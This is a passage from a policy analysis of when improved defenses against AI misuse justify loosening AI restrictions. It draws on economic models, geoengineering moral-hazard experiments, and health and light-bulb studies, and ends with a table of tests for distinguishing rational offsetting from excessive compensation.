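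### When better defenses should not loosen a rule

In the illustrative model, hardening and restrictions are substitutes because each reduces the harm left for the other to prevent. They become complements when a defense works only if a restriction is in place. Improving the defense can then be a reason to keep or even tighten the restriction.

Defenses often need time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a policy that gives an AI to selected defenders first and releases it to everyone later. The head start is useful only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before skilled attackers get an equivalent AI from somewhere else. The chance of this is

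μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years.

With Commey's illustrative values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, the first month of restriction gives defenders an 18 percent chance of being ready in time. If they worked five times more slowly, the chance would be only 4 percent. Faster defenders make the first month of restriction more valuable, so at this stage defensive speed and restriction are complements.

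By the thirteenth month, the restriction and the defense have become substitutes, so extending the restriction helps fast defenders less than slow ones. That month adds about 0.6 percentage points for the fast defenders and 0.9 for the slow ones, because the fast ones have mostly either finished or lost the race.

A head start is wasted if defenders can't use it. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better.

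*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about research that makes AI less likely to escape human control. In its scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months. Without further research, the most advanced AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reducing the danger to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months if all the computing power went into safety research and the research were as productive as the scenario assumes. That fits within the 30 months allowed for development. But if the research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity.

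Other defenses work only against a small number of attacks, and improving them can justify a stricter rule. Suppose an emergency team can stop half of all attacks if there are 20 or fewer in a month, but gets overwhelmed and stops none if there are more. Attackers would launch 40 attacks a month without a restriction and 20 with it. Without the team, the restriction cuts successful attacks from 40 to 20, preventing 20 a month. With the team, it cuts them from 40 to 10, preventing 30. If the restriction burdens people as much as 25 successful attacks a month would, it is worth having only once the team exists.

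In this case, officials might also justify lifting the restriction by pointing out that the team stops half of all attacks. But the team would achieve that rate only under the restriction, and would stop no attacks once the restriction was lifted. Officials therefore need to estimate how well the defense would work under the looser rule.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, notes that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published.

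This matters when officials expect to learn more about a defense. In the first version of the illustrative model, suppose officials think the defense is equally likely to remove 80 percent or 20 percent of the harm. The average is 50 percent, so if they had to make one permanent choice, they would still pick a stringency of 0.96.

But suppose the government will learn the true figure after a year and can then set the rule for a second year. If it can move the rule in either direction, 0.96 is still best for the first year. If it can loosen the rule further but never tighten it, the best choice rises to 1.05. The government gives up a little in the first year to keep the option of a stricter rule in case the defense turns out to be weak. If the second stage lasts ten years instead of one, the best choice is 1.17. The government should still loosen the rule from its original 1.33, but by less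 than half as much as it would if it could tighten the rule later.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually when it can learn about the dangers over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a technology that people can scale up but never scale back. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company may scale it up in each period and adjust the cap as information comes in. Their model can also include the time slower growth gives people to reduce the harm, assuming that harm is no easier to fix once a technology has spread widely.

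Waiting still has drawbacks, and Commey's main concern is that a restriction may delay defenders more than attackers. Well-funded attackers can steal a model, copy its abilities by training on its answers, or use a foreign one, while many hospitals and volunteer programmers can't. In Commey's baseline, after one year of restriction, skilled attackers have a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute, compared with 50 percent for defenders. Releasing the AI then would help defenders more than skilled attackers, if it is equally useful to both. It would help amateurs most, because they had no other way to get it.

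The balance therefore depends on how many amateurs there are, how much damage they do, and how bad it is to lose the ability to recall. Commey finds that if the penalty for irreversible losses is large enough, controlled access is better no matter how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. The calculations don't show which policy is best in practice. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, controlled access came out better in 32 percent of cases, up from 8 percent.

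### Restrictions that weaken by themselves

So far, this section has assumed that a given restriction always blocks the same fraction of harm. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study, Tobias Sytsma (2026) explains why that is unlikely to last. Like Toner, Sytsma starts from the falling cost of matching a capability that someone has already demonstrated. As that cost falls, more of the people the authorities want to keep out find the capability worth acquiring. Enforcement gets harder and, under some conditions, eventually costs more than the government can sustain.

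In Sytsma's framework, export controls and rules on access to cloud computing raise the cost again, which matters most for people who could have decided either way. These measures give governments a limited amount of time, which they can extend by choosing enforcement that doesn't become much more expensive as the number of people to watch grows. As a rough guide to the time available, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the best American ones.

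Suppose the restriction in the illustrative model decays in this way, so that a stringency of r reduces harm only as much as 0.5r used to, and there is no hardening. The best stringency falls only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.30, but harm nearly doubles, from 26.5 to 52.1. If the restriction decays to a fifth of its original effectiveness, the best stringency falls to 0.84 and harm rises to 84.5.

This government and the one that loosened its rule to 0.96 because a defense had removed half the danger cut their restrictions by roughly similar amounts. Both were right to do so, but one country has 19.2 units of harm and the other has 84.5.

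Loosening also offsets less of a new defense's benefit once the restriction has decayed. If the restriction is a fifth as effective as before and the defense removes half the harm, loosening offsets only about 8 percent of the benefit, compared with 45 percent when the restriction worked well. The share is smaller because loosening a weak rule adds little harm. This fits Sytsma's advice to use the time restrictions provide to build defenses, especially controls on the other things an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm. Those may stay scarce after the AI has become easy to get.

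A restriction can even increase harm. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) examines how people choose between channels that society can monitor and channels it can't. Policies that change the relative appeal of these channels can steer people toward the monitored ones, have little effect, or speed up uncontrolled spread. For example, if a company makes its hosted model tedious to use, some customers may download an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Loosening the rules on the hosted model could then reduce harm even if defenses had not improved. The illustrative model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a tighter rule always prevents some harm.

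### What is best for a company

Companies make many of these decisions, and they don't bear all the resulting harm. Commey describes a private developer that weighs its profit against only a share of the harm. Suppose, in the first version of the illustrative model, that a company bears the whole burden of its restriction, as lost sales, but only 40 percent of the harm. Before the defense exists, the company chooses a stringency of 0.85, and harm is 42.6. When the defense removes half the danger, the company lowers stringency to 0.57, and harm falls to 28.4.

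The company chooses the same stringency as the officials who wrongly believed in 80 percent protection. It knows that actual protection is 50 percent, but it ignores 60 percent of the remaining harm, so it also counts only 20 percent of the original harm. Like the well-informed driver who endangers pedestrians, it needs a fine, liability for damage or a binding rule.

The company's offset share is 33 percent, less than the 45 percent that would be best for society. Its response to the defense looks restrained because its rule was too loose to begin with. An analyst who compared only offset shares would rate the company's policy above the one that is best for society.

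In Trammell's model, safety work can benefit a company and hurt everyone else. Suppose the company's k is still 1, but the public values life without AI much more highly and has a k of 10. When S rises from 2 to 4, the company moves from C = 1 to C = 3, as before. Its own expected payoff rises, but the public's falls from 6.7 to 6.1 because the public had more to lose. If a regulator had capped C at 1, the same safety work would have raised the public's payoff to 8.6. Trammell suggests policies of this kind, which both add safety and limit capability.

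Competition can push in the same direction. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model rivals who divide their computing power between safety and performance. When computing gets cheaper for identical rivals, they use it to become safer only if safety doesn't get too much harder to achieve as performance rises. Otherwise, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely.

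A company may also relax because it expects others to provide the safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. If the government sets a weak safety standard for the specialists alone, the developer can cut its own effort, knowing that the specialists must make up the difference. The final product can end up less safe than with no regulation. In one numerical example, this happened in two of three fields, and setting a standard for the developer as well prevented it.

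Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, doesn't find this backfiring effect in a model with several competing specialist firms. Tsoy attributes the effect in Laufer and colleagues' model to its simpler treatment of costs and competition. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards raise safety investment, though strict ones cut profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Still, the developer may invest too little without regulation, because other firms and their customers get part of the benefit. The model covers ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

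A regulator usually knows less than the company about what the AI can do. Koh and Sanguanmoo designed their speed limit for this situation, where the company may also ignore some of the harm or gain more than its share of the benefits. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. The company can go slower if it learns of a danger, but it can't exceed the cap, however eager it is. Other rules guarantee society as good a result in the worst case, but this is the only one of them that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

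## Whether news of a defense lowers support for restrictions

The governments in the last section's models loosen a restriction as soon as they believe a defense has improved. Real governments also answer to voters, companies and lobbyists, some of whom may never hear about the defense or may not care. Others may become more worried, because hearing about the defense also makes them aware of the danger. Excessive compensation can happen only if someone with influence responds to the news by wanting looser rules.

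Researchers have closely studied this kind of response to solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics have long feared that even talking about it would weaken support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

Geoengineering resembles hardening because it would reduce the warming from whatever carbon is in the air, just as a patch protects a hospital whatever AI an attacker has. Emissions cuts resemble restrictions because they limit the danger at its source and burden people who mean no harm. But spraying particles could disrupt monsoons and damage the ozone layer, so people may fear geoengineering itself, while few fear a software patch. Many people also settled their views on climate policy years ago, and views on AI rules may be easier to change. Most of the experiments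 also describe a technology that scientists are still researching, whereas a government that loosens an AI restriction would more likely be reacting to reports of a defense already in use.

### Whether cutting back would be a mistake

Climate researchers often call the feared response "moral hazard", after the tendency of insured people to take less care. The term fits badly because an insurer pays for a policyholder's carelessness, while a society that relied too much on geoengineering would bear the harm itself. Some researchers prefer "risk compensation", and Jebari (2021) proposes "risk-response feedback".

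Reynolds (2015), in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation*, argues that doing less to cut emissions could be the right response to geoengineering. If geoengineering and emissions cuts are substitutes, using more of one and less of the other could leave both people and the environment better off.

Suppose each ton of carbon dioxide does $90 of damage, and a government requires every emissions cut that costs less than that per ton. If geoengineering reliably removed a third of the damage, a ton would do only $60 of harm, and it would be rational offsetting to drop the cuts costing between $60 and $90. If officials mistakenly thought geoengineering removed two thirds of the damage, they would also drop the cuts costing between $30 and $60, which would be excessive compensation because those cuts are still worthwhile.

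Reynolds says geoengineering might even lead to larger emissions cuts through a strong income effect, much as a better car can make a driver want more safety. Governments also promote adaptation to climate change, which could weaken support for emissions cuts just as geoengineering could. Reynolds concludes that this possibility is no reason to restrict geoengineering research if the aim is to minimize climate risk, but accepts that weaker support for emissions cuts could do real harm in some circumstances.

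Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, had already explained why people might cut back too much. Lin, a law professor, starts from evidence that people take more risk when something softens the consequences. In one study, traffic deaths rose by 2 percent for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. Lin expects a similar response to geoengineering, made larger by psychological biases. People tend to underestimate their own risk of harm, and they pay more attention to how impressive a promised result is than to how likely it is. Geoengineering also gives them a sense of control, because one country could do it alone, while emissions cuts need cooperation from many.

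Lin found signs of this in a British public consultation from 2010. Participants called spraying particles "effective", although the organizers had told them about serious difficulties. They also thought it would be "easy to switch off". Spraying would be easy to stop, but temperatures could then rebound quickly. The organizers concluded that geoengineering would not undermine support for emissions cuts, because some participants wanted to combine the two. Lin points out that those participants were discussing milder methods, such as turning plant waste into charcoal to store its carbon.

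Reynolds and Lin could both be right, since Reynolds describes the best response to a technology that works and Lin gives reasons to think people would overrate it. Neither argument shows how the public would respond.

### What happens when people hear about geoengineering

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested this with real money. They recruited 2,500 Americans online in March 2022 and kept the 2,284 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Everyone read about abortion and gene editing, which hid the purpose of the study. For a third text, 910 people read about solar geoengineering, including its risks, 678 read about ordinary ways to limit climate change, and 696 read about racism. Participants could earn up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or one of two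 other charities.

Of the people who read about geoengineering, 15.4 percent gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.8 percent of those who read about racism. In the same order, 15.3 and 15.8 percent clicked on a climate petition, and support for a carbon tax averaged 3.71 and 3.80 on a five-point scale. None of these differences was statistically significant.

A study can miss a real effect, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size. The tests ruled out changes of more than about 5 percentage points in the share of people donating to the climate charity, 6 points in petition clicks and 0.21 points in support for the tax. The researchers call this strong evidence against a meaningful effect, but the limit on donations is fairly loose, because only about 15 percent of people gave to the climate charity and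 a drop of 5 percentage points would mean losing a third of them.

The comparison with people who read about ordinary climate measures is less reassuring. They rated their intention to reduce their own emissions at 3.45 out of 5, while the geoengineering readers averaged 3.25 and the racism readers 3.29. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, a gap of 0.2 between the two climate groups would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. This intention was only one of five outcomes, so the gap could still be due to chance. If the gap is real, reading about geoengineering didn't lower people's intentions, but reading about ordinary measures instead would have raised them.

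Merk and Wagner (2022), in *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement*, found something similar in one of three Facebook experiments. The experiments showed ads for a large American environmental group to about 340,000 users in total and counted how many responded. In the first experiment, 1.88 percent of 171,607 users "liked" the group's page. Ads that presented geoengineering as part of a "rational" or "sensible" climate policy did about as well as ads about clean technology.

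The second experiment, with about 91,000 users, asked people to sign up for the group's newsletter. One ad asked people to support work on reducing emissions. Another made the same request but also described solar geoengineering and warned people not to be distracted by it. Among liberals, 2.06 percent signed up after the first ad and 0.89 percent after the second. Sign-ups among moderates fell from 1.34 to 0.86 percent, and the smaller drop among conservatives was not statistically significant.

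When Merk and Wagner used the same messages to ask for likes from about 82,000 users, the drop disappeared. The geoengineering ad did about as well as the emissions ad among liberals and better among moderates (3.56 percent compared with 2.55 percent). "Little effect" fairly describes most of their results, but not the newsletter experiment. The reason for the drop in that experiment is unclear. The geoengineering ad was longer, and people may have ignored it because it was dull or confusing, not because they cared less about emissions.

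### When support for emissions cuts rises

Some researchers have found the opposite of what critics feared. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote in an imaginary referendum on a carbon tax. The tax would start at $15 per ton and cost the average person about $10 a month. Among people who first read about solar geoengineering, 68.7 percent supported the tax, compared with 65.5 percent of the others.

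That difference of 3.2 percentage points was not statistically significant. It became significant, at 3.5 points, only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people thought the tax would work and how much it would hurt the local economy. People answered those questions after reading about geoengineering, so the text may have influenced their answers, and adjusting for them could then distort the result. The average difference is therefore only weak evidence of a rise.

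The rise was larger among people with egalitarian views, whose support went from 79.8 to 86.1 percent. Support among people who favor social hierarchy stayed at about 46 percent, although it had plenty of room to fall. Lin had predicted that skeptics of climate change, who often favor hierarchy, would be especially likely to treat geoengineering as a reason to do less.

Survey respondents have no money at stake, and surveys don't show how people react to each other. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had 120 students play a game for money in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, players received 100 units of game currency and decided how much to spend on reducing a shared loss. This spending represented emissions cuts. In the last ten rounds, some groups could also use geoengineering. It was free but could not remove the whole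 loss, and the highest level any player chose applied to the whole group, even if it was too much for the others.

In the first five rounds, when the rules were the same for everyone, both sets of players spent about 48 units on emissions cuts. Spending then fell to an average of 32.6 units in the groups without geoengineering, but only to 41.0 in the groups with it, so having the option raised spending by about a quarter.

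The researchers suggest that players spent more on cutting emissions to protect themselves from each other. With lower emissions, nobody needed as much geoengineering, so an enthusiast was less likely to impose too much of it. Groups did use about 25 percent more geoengineering than was best for them. This explanation doesn't apply well to AI. A hospital that patches its software doesn't harm its neighbors, so people have no similar reason to support AI restrictions to prevent too much patching.

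A survey of 2,509 US residents in April 2024 offers another explanation. Researchers showed participants a message about cutting emissions, a balanced message about geoengineering, both or neither, then measured their support for eight climate policies. Every estimated effect was positive, but none was statistically significant. Support was highest among people who saw both messages, but only by 0.05 standard deviations.

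People's beliefs changed more than their support for policies. Those who read about geoengineering became less confident, by 0.14 standard deviations, that technology would solve global warming without large emissions cuts. They also became more worried that delay would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies. A balanced description of this defense made people feel less protected, perhaps because many had vaguely assumed that technology would solve the problem.

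### When people hear that the defense will work

Support can fall when the description is more optimistic. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) gave Americans different accounts of geoengineering. A highly optimistic account, which suggested that society would need to do little else about climate change, reduced support for emissions cuts among conservatives and others alike. A more moderate account did not reduce support.

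This is the closest the climate experiments come to excessive compensation. Scientists don't think geoengineering could come close to replacing emissions cuts, partly because it does nothing to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. Readers who believed the optimistic account overestimated the protection and became less willing to support another way of reducing the danger. Their reasoning may have been sound, since less support would make sense if the account were true, but the account was wrong.

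Players responded similarly in a later version of the geoengineering game that left out the false information. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Players still generally cooperated more on emissions cuts when geoengineering was available, but they spent less on cuts as it became more effective and more certain. Players who stood to gain the most from geoengineering tended to spend less on cuts, while those it could hurt spent more.

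In the game, better geoengineering reduced the damage, so spending less on emissions cuts could be a sensible response. Readers in Raimi and colleagues' study also became less supportive of emissions cuts, but they were responding to an exaggerated account of geoengineering.

The two experiments suggest why so many of the others found little effect. Most of the others described the technology as risky and uncertain, so readers had no strong reason to think that emissions cuts had become less important. An AI company's announcement that its detector has solved the problem of deepfakes might reduce support for restrictions even if a balanced account of the same detector would not.

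### What a null result leaves open

News of a defense could make half of the public more worried and the other half complacent, leaving average support for restrictions unchanged. This could still matter politically if the complacent half includes the people who decide on restrictions.

A null result also doesn't show that people judged the defense correctly. People who kept the same views after learning about geoengineering may have responded too little if it would work well, but they were right not to change if it would work badly. A null result could also occur because people skimmed the text and forgot it.

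The public may also matter less than other groups. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, an introduction to the geoengineering debate, notes that individual attitudes are weak evidence of how companies, industry groups or governments would behave. Wagner drew a similar lesson from the Facebook experiments, telling Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want" (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?*, 2024). In an earlier policy brief, *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner called the weakening of climate efforts "clearly real" and predicted that vested interests would use geoengineering as an excuse. The experiments didn't test that prediction, so they didn't overturn it.

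Lin argues that oil companies and electric utilities would gain by persuading the public that geoengineering is cheap and painless, because they would have to pay much of the cost of cutting emissions. In 2009, the co-director of a geoengineering project at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Congress that techniques such as spraying particles were "very likely to be a feasible and effective means of cooling the planet." Lin reports that the institute had also financed attacks on climate science. But the project's other co-director warned that geoengineering should complement emissions cuts, and thought it implausible that any national leader would call it a safe alternative.

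A company that knowingly exaggerates how well a defense works isn't mistaken itself, but the officials it persuades may loosen restrictions more than the defense justifies. Surveys of the public would not detect this, especially when a few officials can change the rules quickly, as the US government did when it reversed its restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

There is less evidence about officials and experts, and it is mixed. Merk and Wagner cite a survey in which ordinary people lowered their support for emissions cuts because of geoengineering but experts did not. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate game in which players acting as citizens didn't become complacent, but players acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. Officials with that expectation might hold back a useful defense because they fear a public reaction that wouldn't happen. SRM360 informally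 surveyed 29 people in the field in November 2025, and they disagreed about whether geoengineering would speed up or slow down emissions cuts.

### Evidence about AI

No recent preprint appears to report an experiment testing whether news of better defenses against AI misuse changes people's support for AI rules, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest studies examine related attitudes.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk or who know more about it are more likely to support regulating it. In an experiment in the same study that varied the features of possible regulations, people on average preferred safety over innovation and government authority over private authority. The experiment did not vary how well society could defend itself, so it can't show whether people would accept looser rules in a safer world.

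*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that asked about measures such as slowing AI development or banning advanced AI. Again, people who saw more risk tended to want more regulation. People who trusted AI companies and AI technologies were less inclined to support restrictions. The seven-country study found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation, so the effect of trust in companies may depend on the country, the year or the wording of the questions.

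These surveys compare different people at one time, so they do not show that news of a defense would reduce support for restrictions by making AI seem less dangerous. Someone who sees little risk in AI may also dislike regulation in general, and a worried person who learns that hospitals have patched their software might still support AI rules. News of a defense could even make AI seem more dangerous. For example, a person who learns that DNA companies screen their orders for dangerous viruses may not have realized that anyone could try to order one.

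*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports an experiment that varied safeguards for the AI itself, not for people whom someone might harm with it. Members of the public and AI researchers imagined working at a technology company whose largest AI model had feelings. Some learned that safeguards reduced the chance that the AI would suffer, some learned that there were none, and others learned nothing either way. Participants then said how much they supported the company's project, which is different from supporting a law. Researchers could run a similar experiment in which they tell people about DNA screening or faster patching and ask what rules they want, but they would also have to measure how much protection people thought the defense gave.

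## How an analyst could tell the two apart

An experiment could show that news of a defense makes people want looser AI rules without showing whether they are wrong to want them. Likewise, when a government has already loosened a rule, an analyst still has to work out how much of the change the defense justified, how much came from overrating the defense, and how much had other causes.

### Splitting one change into three parts

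Besides rational offsetting and mistaken belief, incentives and unrelated politics can loosen a rule, for example when an industry lobbies or a new party takes office.

An analyst can quantify this split with the illustrative model, in which the best stringency without a defense was 1.33. Suppose a defense removes half the harm, officials believe it removes 80 percent, and a new administration friendly to industry counts only half of the harm it expects. That administration sets stringency at 0.35, a reduction of 0.98. The defense's actual protection justifies 0.37 of the reduction, because the best stringency is now 0.96. The false belief lowers stringency by another 0.39, to 0.57, and counting only half of the expected harm lowers it by the remaining 0.22.

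The last two figures depend on which effect the analyst calculates first. Starting with politics gives 0.31 for politics and 0.30 for belief. Neither order is more correct, so it is best to report the results from both.

An analyst can't learn any of this from the total of 0.98. A government would also choose 0.35 if it counted all the harm and had a defense that really removed 90 percent of it, or if it had no defense and ignored 90 percent of the harm.

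The loosening that remains after subtracting the effects of protection and belief may still be justified. Officials may have dropped a rule because the capability had already spread, as Toner expects, or because AI turned out to be more useful than they thought. An analyst should look for such reasons before blaming lobbyists.

An insured AI developer is a clearer case of bad incentives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that moral hazard grows with the amount of coverage. If the developer already knows exactly how dangerous its model is, better information would not make it more careful, but a deductible or a premium that rises with risk might.

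Economists have met this problem in many settings, because people's choices reflect both what they want and what they believe. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Manski imagines six types of proposer, each either selfish or fair and each holding one of three beliefs about which offers would succeed. If the sum is $100, four of the six types offer $50, so a selfish proposer who expects low offers to fail can make the same offer as a fair one.

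Researchers often get around this by assuming that people know the facts, which can lead to badly wrong conclusions. Manski shows that a researcher who wrongly assumes that students consider their own ability when predicting their future earnings may conclude that students don't care about earnings. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that officials know a defense is weak may conclude that the officials don't care about harm, when they actually trusted the defense. Manski recommends asking people to state their expectations as probabilities.

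### How health economists separated error from incentives

*Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance* (Baicker, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2015) deals with a similar problem in medicine. Insured patients pay only part of the price of their care, so they may use care that is worth more to them than their share but less than its full cost. Economists treat this as moral hazard, and the patient is not making a mistake. *Behavioral hazard* is misuse of care through error, such as forgetting to take pills or believing that a useless treatment works.

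In their 2012 working paper, Baicker and colleagues apply the distinction to an experiment with people who had just left the hospital after a heart attack. Some had their usual insurance, with copayments of $12 to $20, and others got three kinds of heart medicine for free. Over the next year, patients with free medicine used $106 more of it on average than the others.

Patients with ordinary insurance paid about a quarter of the price. If they judged the medicine correctly, they skipped only medicine that was worth less to them than their share of the price. The extra $106 of medicine would then be worth at most $26.50, and at least $79.50 of the spending would be waste.

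But the death rate from cardiovascular causes was 0.3 percentage points lower among patients with free medicine. If each life is worth $1 million, which the researchers call a crude figure, that is a benefit of $3,000 per patient, and free medicine produces a net gain of $2,894 instead of a loss of $79.50. The difference in deaths was not statistically significant, so the $3,000 is uncertain, but patients with free medicine also had significantly fewer heart attacks and other vascular events.

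Both calculations start from the same $106 of extra use but reach opposite conclusions, and only the health data can show which is right. Baicker and colleagues express the error as the price a patient pays for a little more care minus what that care is worth. Patients who would not pay 25 cents for medicine that did them $28 of good greatly undervalued it. With AI rules, the loosening corresponds to the $106 of extra use, and an analyst needs a measure of actual protection in place of the health data.

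These patients underused something that was good for them. According to the review *Economic Evidence on Cost Sharing and Alternative Insurance Designs*, later studies also use "behavioral hazard" mainly for underuse. Excessive compensation is closer to overuse, such as demanding a medically pointless scan for back pain. Baicker and colleagues concede that overuse is harder to identify as a mistake. The scan might give the patient peace of mind that nobody measured. Likewise, a government that seems to have loosened an AI rule too far might see benefits that the analyst missed.

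An analyst can deal with this by asking how large the unmeasured benefit or drawback would have to be to justify the choice. For the heart patients, unmeasured side effects would have to be as bad as losing $2,894 a year, which seems unlikely for these medicines. In the illustrative model, officials who loosened the rule from 0.96 to 0.57 because of a false belief spared honest users 6.0 units of burden but allowed 9.2 more units of harm. Their choice would be justified only if the benefit to honest users were about 50 percent larger than estimated. Analysts can debate whether that is plausible more easily than they can debate whether officials were "too relaxed".

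Baicker and colleagues also describe a way to detect patients' errors without health data. A text message reminding patients to take their pills shouldn't affect people who have already weighed the costs and benefits. If the message raises use as much as a $10 cut in the copayment would, and it only moves people closer to valuing the medicine correctly, they must have been undervaluing it by at least $10.

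### Correcting a belief and watching the choice

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, similarly used accurate information to study light bulbs. Several countries had banned incandescent bulbs, partly on the theory that shoppers overlook the cost of electricity. If that theory is right, shoppers who learn the cost should be willing to pay more for an efficient bulb.

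The researchers gave 1,533 Americans $10 each and had them choose between one compact fluorescent bulb and four incandescent ones at 15 combinations of prices. Some participants then read that eight years of light would cost $16 with the fluorescent bulb and $56 with incandescent bulbs, and answered a quiz question to check that they had understood. The control group read facts about bulb sales unrelated to running costs. Everyone then chose again at the same 15 combinations. The researchers picked one of each participant's choices at random, sent them those bulbs and paid out the rest of the $10, so careless answers could cost participants money.

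When the two packages had the same price, the information raised the share of people choosing the fluorescent bulb by about 12 percentage points, to 77 percent. It also raised the amount people would pay for that bulb, relative to the incandescent ones, by an average of $2.30. If the information only corrected mistakes, $2.30 is how much people had been undervaluing the bulb on average.

Many people still preferred incandescent bulbs after learning the cost. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that mistakes about running costs could justify a subsidy of about $3 for fluorescent bulbs but not a ban on incandescent ones, because a ban would hurt people who knew what they were choosing. Similarly, an official who still wants a loose AI rule after learning how well a defense works may just have different priorities.

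The method depends on the information having no other effect, an assumption that Allcott and Taubinsky call "perhaps the greatest weakness of this approach." For example, people might change their answers to please the experimenters. To check, the researchers also told some participants about the fluorescent bulb's drawbacks, including mercury and a slow warm-up, and got about the same results. They also had some participants skip the first round of choices, in case people repeated their earlier answers to be consistent, and again found no difference.

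In a second experiment, at a large home improvement retailer, information had no statistically significant effect on what shoppers bought. The researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 5 percentage points. Shoppers may have already had more information in the store, or been too busy to use it. So an effect found in a quiet survey may not appear in a legislature.

After a $1 discount on the fluorescent bulb, information raised its share by 7 points instead of 12, because fewer people were close to changing their minds. An AI survey that asked only whether to keep or abolish a rule would likewise miss shifts in opinion too small to change someone's answer. Asking how strict the rule should be, before and after the correction, would reveal those shifts.

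Parry, Williams and colleagues ran something close to a belief-correction experiment about AI in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. They asked 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology to predict the results of a laboratory trial. Novices in the trial attempted three core tasks relevant to making a virus. Some had help from mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the novices with AI would complete all three tasks. The actual figure was 5.2 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for those without AI.

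Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Their very large error about the novices had caused at most a modest error in their estimates of the risk.

This test could not isolate the effect of learning the results, because everyone in the second survey learned them and the forecasters also saw each other's predictions. It also corrected a belief about what AI can do rather than how well a defense works. It measured forecasts of risk but not which rules the forecasters wanted, and someone whose risk estimate falls by a third might still want the same rules.

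### Tests for AI policy

The table lists six tests and the result each explanation predicts. The first two are about beliefs, which are part of the definition of excessive compensation. The other four use circumstantial evidence, which is often easier to get but usually has some innocent explanation.

| Test | Data needed | Rational offsetting | Excessive compensation | Incentives or politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
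| Compare beliefs with protection | Officials' estimates from before the decision; measured protection | Estimates match protection | Estimates exceed protection | Estimates match, but the rule is looser than they justify |
| Correct the belief | Preferred stringency before and after accurate information; a control group | Little change | Preferred stringency rises | Little change |
| Check the timing | Dates of announcement, deployment and rule change | Loosening follows deployment | Loosening follows the announcement | Loosening follows elections, lobbying or rivals' releases |
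| Compare several defenses | Measured protection and loosening for each | More loosening where protection is greater | Loosening tracks claims and publicity | Loosening tracks money or votes at stake |
| Check the scope | Hazards that the defense covers; hazards that the rule covers | Loosening stays within the hardened hazard | Loosening spreads to other hazards | Loosening reaches whichever rules cost industry most |
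| Watch what happens after a failure | Date and size of the failure; later rule changes | Rule tightens to match the lost protection | Rule stays loose until officials lose faith, then tightens sharply | Rule stays loose |

#### Compare beliefs with protection

Officials may say in public whatever suits their policy, so a private estimate made before the decision is better evidence than a speech. The analyst should ask officials for a number, such as how many of 100 attempted attacks the defense would stop. Manski suggests letting people give a range if they are unsure. The analyst should also ask how much danger officials saw before the defense existed, to distinguish general complacency about AI from a misjudgment of the defense.

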